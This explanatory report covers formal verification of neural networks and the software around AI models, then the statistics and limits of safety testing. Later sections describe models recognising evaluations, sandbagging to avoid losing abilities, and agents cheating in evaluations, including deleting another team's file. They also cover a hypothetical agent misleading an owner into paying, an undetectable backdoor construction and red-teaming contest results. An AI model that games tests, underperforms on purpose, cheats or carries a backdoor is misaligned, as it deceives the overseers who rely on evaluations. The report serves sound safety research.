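Proofs about networks come closest to ordinary safety claims when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu system advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version that researchers study has 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice.

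Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. The first attempts to check the ten properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

Such a property covers every situation in a stated range, whereas local robustness covers only small changes to recorded examples. But it still describes only the network's advice. A proof that the aircraft won't collide would also need a world model, which describes the aircraft's sensors and movements and how the pilots respond.

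Some of the competition's problems include a model of the system being controlled. In a group called cersyve, the verifier has to show that the set of states a network has marked out is safe and that the controller never takes the system out of it. If both are true, a system that starts in the set stays there forever, by the same induction that makes a modification gate work. The cersyve tasks have only two to six variables. Another group concerns a drone, and its model is a second neural network that researchers trained to imitate the drone's motion. A proof there applies to the imitation, so somebody still has to measure how closely it matches a real drone.

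Proving properties of a network is harder when its input comes from a camera, because nobody can write down the set of all images the camera might take. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images, researchers trained a generator that draws an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands. A proof covers only the images that the generator can draw, so it excludes any kind of shadow that the generator never draws.

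### Attempts on language models

Transformers are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks, partly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1, and a verifier needs a linear upper bound on q × k. One correct bound is q − k + 1. It equals the product when q and k are both 1, but when q is 1 and k is −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. Another correct bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that second point but gives 3 when q is −1 and k is 1, where the product is also −1.

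Liu, Zhang and Zhao developed ways to choose between these bounds or blend them in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). They tested the methods on 1,400 robustness tasks, using ten small transformers that classify text as positive or negative. The new bounds were more precise on most tasks, but Liu and colleagues say that transformer verification is at a very early stage.

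Attention also uses *softmax* to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Raising one score lowers the share of every other position, so the verifier can't treat the positions separately. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an exact bound on a weighted sum of these shares when the verifier has only the range of each score.

The total is smallest when the positions with the smallest weights have the highest possible scores and the rest have the lowest possible scores. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so with 32 positions there are 33 combinations to try instead of about 4.3 billion.

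On images of handwritten digits, this raised the share of cases a verifier could prove from 20% to 78% when the network only had to tell 0 from 1. With all ten digits, the method proved 1.2%. In artificial tests, it proved 18% of cases with four positions and none with 32 or more, and a chatbot may have to handle many thousands of positions. The proofs failed because the ranges omit how the scores depend on one another.

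Another approach is to verify a model in pieces. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds on how far single layers of language models can differ from simpler stand-ins that people use to interpret them. They do this for GPT-2 and for larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Their verifier can't yet handle a whole model.

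One proposal is to prove, for each block of layers, that every input in a certain box produces an output inside the next block's box. The proofs would then link up from the first block to the last. At present, the boxes don't fit together. In one layer of GPT-2, the usable box was about five times too small.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a way to translate language models into a simpler kind of machine that computer scientists know how to analyse. The paper also shows that this is impractical so far, because the translation needs a table whose size grows exponentially with the length of text it considers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of two tokens, the table would have about 10^18 entries. Nobody has tried the method on a real transformer.

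Larger models can be checked if the claim is much narrower. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to one prompt. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.3. If "Yes" passes the test and "No" fails it, the probability of passing is between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the other answers are. The method narrows this range by repeatedly extending the most probable unfinished answer. Unlike an estimate from samples, the range has no statistical uncertainty.

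Wadhwa and colleagues applied this method to five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and limited the answers to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counts as safe if the answer passes with a probability of at least 90%, so a "safe" prompt may still produce a bad answer one time in ten. They gave the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic language. The method proved 279 of them risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so verifying essay-length answers would be infeasible.

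### How far this is from frontier models

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 with its weights open to the public, has about a trillion parameters and can serve for comparison:

| System | Parameters | What a successful proof covers | How many times larger Kimi K2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | Every situation in a stated range | 77 million |
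| Vision transformer in VNN-COMP | At most 76,000 | Small changes to one image | 13 million |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 7,200 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Short answers to one prompt | 14 |

The proofs cover less as the systems in the table get larger, so the last row does not mean that verification has nearly caught up. Nobody has proved anything about Llama 3.3 70B that is comparable to the ACAS Xu properties.

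More hardware will help somewhat. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights, and splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use rather than proving anything useful. When they added branch and bound, most of the memory went to the slopes of the lines for each unit, not the weights. More memory also doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

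### From a small region to "does no harm"

If someone proved local robustness for the largest language models, the proof would show that small changes to certain prompts don't change the answer. This would protect against some attacks, but it wouldn't show that the answer is safe. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust, and so is an assistant that gives the same dangerous instructions in reply to every version of a request.

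A local robustness proof also covers only inputs close to chosen examples. For a 32 by 32 colour image, if each colour value can change by up to one step in 255, the region around one example fills about one part in 10^6468 of the space of possible inputs. This fraction exaggerates the problem because most of the space is meaningless noise, but the space also contains all the other photographs that people might take, which a proof for 200 chosen photographs doesn't cover.

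The numerical size of a change also doesn't always match what people consider small. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can alter many of its colour values by more than ε, although it looks the same. Replacing "may" with "must" in a contract changes only one word but can reverse the correct answer to a question about the contract, so a model that gave the same answer for both versions would be wrong about one of them.

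A proof that a system does no harm would need a region that includes every situation the system could meet, and a set of permitted outputs that excludes every harmful one. Better verifiers could handle larger regions, but they wouldn't supply a definition of harm. In the toxicity tests, Wadhwa and colleagues used a classifier called Detoxify to decide which answers were acceptable, so the results are only as reliable as that classifier.

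Großmann adds that systems that each behave as intended can still cause harm together, for instance by competing. A proof about one network doesn't show how thousands of copies of it will affect one another.

Narrower uses are more promising. The competition's largest set of problems, 1,080 of the 3,373, concerns small networks that classify sentences. One of these networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. An existing language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. Researchers generated variations of each question and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The verifier has to show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

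This set comes with a proposal to use verified classifiers to screen what reaches a larger system. A proof would guarantee how the small network classifies every input in the box, but it would not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. It also would not cover a user's question if the wording put it outside every box.

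## Proving properties of the software around a model

A company that offers a language model to the public also runs a lot of ordinary software that passes requests to the model and controls which tools it may use. Programmers have known for decades how to prove properties of such software. They seldom did so because the proofs took so much work, but AI has now greatly reduced that work.

### Why code is easier to prove correct

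Suppose the owner of the payment program corrects her specification to limit payments to $100 a day. A programmer adds a running total that starts each day at zero. When a request arrives, the program calculates the sum of the total and the requested amount. If the sum is $100 or less, the program sends the money and saves the sum as the new total. Otherwise it does nothing.

The proof has to cover any number of requests in any order. It relies on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every request. Here the invariant is that the total equals what the program has sent today and is at most $100. At the start of the day both amounts are zero, and the program sends money only after checking that the new total is within the limit. So the invariant holds all day.

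Working code usually works for a reason that the programmer more or less had in mind, and a proof spells that reason out. A trained network has no written design for a proof to follow, so verifiers have to divide its inputs into more and more cases.

Code also has exact *semantics*, meaning fixed rules for what each instruction does. The proof above used the arithmetic of ordinary whole numbers, but a computer may use different rules. If the program stores cents as signed 32-bit numbers, the largest value it can store is 2,147,483,647, and on most processors adding 1 to that gives −2,147,483,648. Suppose the program has already sent one cent and the next request is for $21,474,836.47. The sum is negative, which is below the limit, so the program sends the $21 million. A proof using the processor's rules would fail at the addition and reveal the bug.

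### What proofs used to cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. For most software, bugs were expected to cost less than this kind of proof.

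Changes also took a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the seL4 team needed about a person-year to re-verify the kernel after adding one feature, a mechanism for replying to messages. With more automatic tools, engineers at Amazon found that code that had passed verification could stop passing after a small, seemingly unrelated edit.

AI helps prove properties of software because a language model can propose thousands of invariants and proofs, and a proof checker rejects the bad ones. Donaldson noticed a sharp improvement in late 2025. He also cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes.

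He is less sure that AI will help much with fully automatic verification, since no model can reduce the number of states a program has. But he suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than solving an NP-hard problem. That would fit the payment program, whose proof followed the programmer's reasoning.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. In each test, a small program called the entry point passes the input to the library being tested. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had turned many of these tests into proofs.

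EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method, which took these steps:

1. The researchers took the test and its library as a compiled program for RISC-V, a comparatively simple type of processor.
2. They expressed the test's expected outcome as a property of that machine code. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).
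3. Claude wrote a proof in the proof assistant Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the property.

The proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

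That is 900 times as much proof as seL4 has, but it proves a much weaker property. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its design requires, while this proof shows only that the library does not crash. A library that gave the same wrong answer for every file would satisfy that property. The proof is still useful because attackers often break into computers through memory errors.

The attempt also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its memory buffer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) mentions bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anyone can confirm a bug without trusting the proofs by running the program on the input that triggers it.

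Claude proved a stronger property for one program, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. Most software has no such standard, so somebody would have to write a specification first.

The no-crash proofs assume a processor that behaves as the researchers describe, a simplified Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. They also assume that the program contains all its library code, but most programs load some of it when they start. The proofs don't cover functions that the test never calls. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the corrected version, not to the copies people already have. Claude could not prove the specifications for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing those specifications along with a selection of the proofs.

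### Proofs for the processors people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are much harder to describe. The security company Zellic and its collaborator V12 started work on x86 in September 2026 and published a first proof six weeks later. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains why even a simple program is difficult to verify.

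Before a typical C program runs its own first line, the standard library glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions on x86 as musl, a simpler library, does on RISC-V. The glibc version of one routine for comparing text, which Zellic had to deal with, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the musl version.

Their Lean proof covers a whole run of a small program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the program's own code must end in a specified way. A run may crash earlier, during start-up, but the proof limits what it can do before then. The proof assumes one particular model of processor and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It shows that such proofs are possible on x86, but not yet at the scale Claude reached on RISC-V.

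Google DeepMind has proved deeper properties of software for ARM processors, which most phones use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified machine code from the messaging service Signal. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secret again after a theft. Earlier proofs about protocols like Signal's mostly concerned the design, but a coding mistake can make software insecure even when its design is sound.

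The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs cover a test program for conversations between two people, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

### What could be secured in an AI system

*Inference servers*, which run a trained model and send back its answers, are a promising target for verification. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland have begun Keystone, a project to build verified inference servers, with money from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Donaldson points out that inference has an unusually clean specification, because a transformer's weights and the preceding text determine the next-token calculation exactly.

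To save time, real servers process many customers' requests together, and if two prompts begin with the same words, they may reuse the stored calculation for that part. A bug in the code that does this could leak one customer's text to another. The Keystone team wants to prove that a server with these optimizations still calculates the right function. The proof will presumably also have to account for rounding, since computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

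Other parts of an AI system allow similar proofs:

| Component | A property that someone could prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | The output follows from the model's weights and this customer's text | Whether the answer is true or harmless |
| Permission check | No tool runs unless the check approves the request | Whether the permissions are sensible |
| Sandbox (a closed environment for running code) | Code inside cannot read or change files outside | What people do with the results |
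| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code specifies | Whether the source code is right |
| Chip | Unauthorised requests cannot change its settings | Physical tampering and faults |

The verified kernel seL4 can already serve as the core of a sandbox, and CompCert is a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Verification of AI chips is at an earlier stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) studies access control in NVDLA, an open-source chip design for running neural networks, but only in the module that receives requests to change the chip's settings.

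The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for such proofs on the grounds that people can't fully monitor AI agents and that a proof removes a whole class of weaknesses at once. According to a summary on Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the research organisation RAND has studied whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure AI runs on.

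### Verified software with bugs

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". Verified systems, including seL4 and CompCert, have had bugs. Nobody needs to review the proofs, but people have to trust the definitions, the description of the machine and the proof checker. These form the *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean.

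In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, with randomly generated programs. They found errors in a part that the proof didn't cover. CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large to fit, which the proof had allowed because its description of the processor omitted the size limit. They found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

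A 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. All were in parts that the proofs relied on but did not check: the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected each system to the outside world.

Proving properties of machine code directly reduces what has to be trusted, because the proof doesn't rely on the compiler. One description of a processor also works for programs in every language. The trusted part can still be large. The Signal proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times the length of the seL4 kernel, but people can at least reuse the processor description for other programs and test it against real chips.

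Researchers can test specifications too. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. To test that specification, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known special cases.

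The software can also differ from the formal description that a proof is about. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a Lean description of a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the Lean description would apply to the toolkit only if the two matched.

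Keles adds that readers once relied on reputation. A proof took years, so they could assume that its authors hadn't proved something trivial, and other researchers examined the result and built on it. Now that AI produces such proofs in bulk, he wants people to say which properties they verified and what they trusted. This seems right, and a statement like "Verified not to crash on inputs under 64 MB, on a simplified RISC-V Linux machine" is hardly longer than the headlines.

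### What a verified container leaves open

Suppose the payment company lets an AI agent handle its invoices. The agent runs in a verified sandbox and can move money only by sending requests to the payment program, which has a proved limit of $100 a day. The limit holds however clever the agent is and however often it rewrites itself, because its rewrites don't change the payment program.

A false assumption about the hardware could still let the agent exceed the limit, as with the capacitor hidden in a chip. In 2015, researchers at Google took control of Linux computers with a program that repeatedly read the same memory cells, which disturbed neighbouring cells and changed their contents. Ordinary descriptions of a processor don't allow for this effect, and a proof that assumed reliable memory would not have protected against the attack.

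Even if every assumption holds, the agent can act through people. It might falsely tell the owner that a supplier will cancel her contract unless she pays $7,341.18 today. She pays from her own bank account, and the agent has broken no rule, because it only sent a message. To rule this out, the specification would have to define which messages mislead people, and nobody knows how to write that definition. Keles compares software to a car, where engineers can specify the engine precisely but have no formula for a good seat. The closer software is to its users, the more it resembles the seat, so advice is especially hard to specify.

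The company could let the agent answer only "approve" or "reject" for each invoice. The agent would then have little room to persuade anyone, but it could no longer explain why an invoice looks suspicious or suggest a cheaper supplier. If the company allows free text, the agent might convince the owner to raise the limit to $10,000, and the payment program would enforce the new limit as reliably as the old one.

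## What testing can establish

A person who reads an agent's message and checks the facts can usually tell whether it would mislead the owner. Testing requires only this judgement, not an advance definition of misleading messages, which nobody can write. The company can give the agent 10,000 invoices, check every message it sends and count the misleading ones. If there are none, the company can calculate an upper limit on how often the agent misleads people, although the calculation depends on assumptions that may fail for a capable AI.

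### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of invoices, and a failure on one invoice makes failures on the others neither more nor less likely. The agent handles each invoice properly with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it handles n in a row properly is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If the failure rate p is 3/n, the probability of n clean trials is about e^(−3), or 5%, and it is lower if p is larger. So n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

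| Clean trials | Limit on the failure rate | Failures a day within that limit, at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

Yao thinks society will demand that powerful AI fail at most once in a billion trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so testing to that standard takes three billion trials. Running them would take 95 years at one a second, or 35 days at 1,000 a second, and somebody has to judge every result. If the judge misses half of all failures, the test needs twice as many trials. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

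The true failure rate may be far below the limit. For the payment program with the forgotten exception for $7,341.18, 1,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.3%, but the true rate is about one in 4.3 billion. The rule limits only how often random requests cause a failure, so the owner is still at risk from a thief who knows the amount.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule applies only if the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same, and its behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is testing it.

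*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use. Suppose the agent fails on one in ten invoices from foreign suppliers, and these make up 1% of its work. If the 10,000 test invoices are all domestic, the agent may pass every test, giving a limit of 0.03%, but its real failure rate is at least 0.1%. Developers can reduce the problem by testing on data from a small early release. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that this doesn't help with changes over time. Users find new purposes for a system after its release, and attackers look for whatever the tests left out.

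Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even small, harmless-looking differences in the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester makes 10,000 invoices by changing the names and dates on 100 originals, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 trials would. Agents can also influence one another. In August 2026, METR found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated.

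Strictly, the count restarts at zero whenever a developer changes the system. Results from the old version are still some evidence about a similar new one, but the rule can't be used to calculate how much. A developer who needed 35 days of testing for each version could not release a new version every month. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks changes even without an update, because it starts its thousandth task with different information than its first.

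### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model recognised every test and behaved well only during tests, it could pass any number of them and still have any failure rate in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of models at work in chats and programming tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether somebody needed the output or only wanted to measure the model's performance. The questions differed between models because wording that worked well for one could work badly for another.

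The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best, so the newer models now in use may do better. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 for an earlier group of models, and up to 0.95 when the records showed agents using tools.

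These figures show what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The score also depends on which real conversations are used in the comparison, because all the models tended to find conversations with Claude more realistic than those with other systems. Li and colleagues could only partly correct this flaw.

Other evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which sometimes mentions that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which saw this in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing so.

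Awareness of testing can affect a model's behaviour. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compares how models behave with and without a notice that they are being evaluated. With the notice, they distorted information less and took fewer risky shortcuts, but they underperformed slightly more on tasks that tested for underperformance. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore accidentally raise a model's safety scores by including articles about AI testing in the training data.

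A model could pass its tests without recognising all of them, by misbehaving only when it had strong evidence that the situation was real and behaving well whenever it was unsure. Realistic tests would make such a model somewhat safer even after testing ended, because it would find it harder to tell real situations from tests.

### What developers do about it

One remedy is to build tests from real use. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the assistant's last reply and having a new model write another. The user's messages are genuine, but the earlier replies still come from the old model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the old model persisted even when they replaced the last nine messages. The method is also harder to use with agents, because repeating an agent's work requires a copy of the files, websites and accounts it used.

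Anthropic has tried to suppress models' awareness of being tested by *steering*, or adjusting a model's internal numerical values while it runs. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to take misaligned actions in some tests designed to tempt it. The model's good behaviour in those tests without steering may therefore have depended partly on recognising them, though steering can also have side effects unrelated to awareness.

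Li and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score beside every safety result. The score would help readers judge how much weight to give the result, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

### Deliberate underperformance

Developers also test whether a model could do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a weapon. A high score usually shows that the model has the ability, but a low score might mean either that it lacks the ability or that it is holding back, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

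In a typical experiment, researchers give the model a reason to fail and compare its score with its usual one. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a version with data-analysis questions. The researchers tell the model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that if it scores high on a dangerous-capability test, developers will modify it so that it can no longer pursue that goal. They then compare its answers when it sees either the question alone or the question with a note stating that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to the removal of some of its abilities.

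Apollo Research had used a similar design in late 2024, with multiplication problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of them correctly when its instructions favoured a high score, and 34% when it had read that a high score would lead developers to remove its abilities.

Models can also underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers measured each model's normal score, then asked it to aim for particular lower scores. Several closed models could do this to a marked degree, and models that were better at reasoning and following instructions tended to be more susceptible. The experiment did not test whether models underperform without being told to.

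Psychologists can test whether a patient is faking memory loss by checking for scores well below chance. On questions with four options, someone who is guessing gets about 25% right. A score of 10 or less out of 100 would happen by luck about once in 7,300 attempts, so it suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models, but when told to do badly, the models tended to favour options in a particular position instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing. More capable models could presumably aim for 25%, or for 60% when they could have scored 90%.

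Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. This normally lowers its score, so a rise suggests the noise has disrupted whatever was suppressing its performance. The type of task also affects whether a model succeeds in underperforming. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models wrote that they intended to underperform on programming tasks but then produced correct code.

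### Cheating, and what a large test programme yields

A high score can be misleading if the model cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations of leading models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting flaws in a simulated system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. Cheating can also be hard to spot. The American standards agency NIST uses an automated tool to search records of past tests for cheating, but warns that the tool may miss some cases.

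The security company Gray Swan tests for cheating directly and published results for 20 models in December 2026. Its programme consists of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and it runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

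| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck, so a company choosing a model can learn a lot from it. Small differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

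The figures are much weaker as evidence that any model is safe. If a model never cheated in 125 runs, five for each scenario, that would only put its cheating rate below 2.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always ended the same way, the 125 runs would count as about 25 trials, and the limit would be 11%. Even the best score would mean cheating in about eight of every 1,000 tasks like these. The rate on other tasks could be higher or lower, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the work people give to agents. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

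### A backdoor that no feasible test can find

More realistic and more numerous tests would still miss some failures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the company can plant a *backdoor* that this check would miss. The backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any loan approved by changing a few unimportant digits in the application.

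The backdoor uses a *digital signature*. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but cannot use that key to forge a new one. The dishonest company does the following:

1. It trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a routine that treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature.
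3. If the signature is valid for the message, the routine approves the loan. If not, the honest classifier decides.
4. The company sells valid signatures to applicants.

The honest classifier and the altered one can differ only on applications with a valid signature. To find such an application, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature. So if forgery is infeasible, no efficient *black-box* test, meaning one that chooses inputs and observes outputs, can tell the two classifiers apart. Seeing signed applications doesn't help either, because a secure signature scheme prevents people from using old signatures to make new ones.

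The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two very large primes is the usual candidate, since a computer can do it quickly but may be unable to recover the primes from the result. Researchers know how to build a signature scheme from any one-way function. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, so if it is false, the bank's other security is at risk too.

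A limit from the rule of three would still be correct for the altered classifier, because honest applicants would almost never trigger the backdoor. But it would not protect against an applicant who had bought a signature.

Someone who read the classifier's code might notice the routine that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also designed backdoors, for two simple kinds of network, that no efficient algorithm can detect even with access to every weight and all the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. This result needs stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. It also covers only networks whose first layer stays random. Developers train every layer of most networks, and whether these backdoors would survive that training is an open question.

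The bank has some defences that don't require it to find the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company followed the training method. This works only if the bank already knows how to train the classifier and is paying for computing power, not expertise. It could also add noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing, which would spoil a signature hidden in the least significant digits. But a company that expected this could design a backdoor that needed larger changes to the application. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged, so further training may not remove the backdoor.

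This concerns what a saboteur could do and is not evidence that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. It matters for superintelligence because an AI that helps train its successor would be in the same position as the dishonest company.

### Looking for failures on purpose

In red-teaming, testers use the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, rather than choosing inputs at random. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in a contest in March and April 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. The overall success rate was about 2.8%, ranging from 0.3% against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% against the least resistant.

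A rate of 0.3% is low for a single attempt, but attackers can try many times. If every attempt had the same chance, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

Each successful red-team attack proves that a failure exists, and developers can then try to fix it. A lack of successful attacks is harder to interpret. The rule of three can't be used to bound the failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample, and a better attacker may succeed later. Red-teaming is best at showing how much effort an attack currently takes. It finds only failures that the participants can recognise, which may be a serious limit when the system understands more than they do.

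Simple repetition also finds failures that a single test would miss. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests and gave each to five small models without any tricks to get around their safety training. They first looked at one answer per request, built from the likeliest word at each step. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
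|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So a refusal often means that a harmful answer is unlikely, not that it is impossible.

### Estimating what is too rare to see

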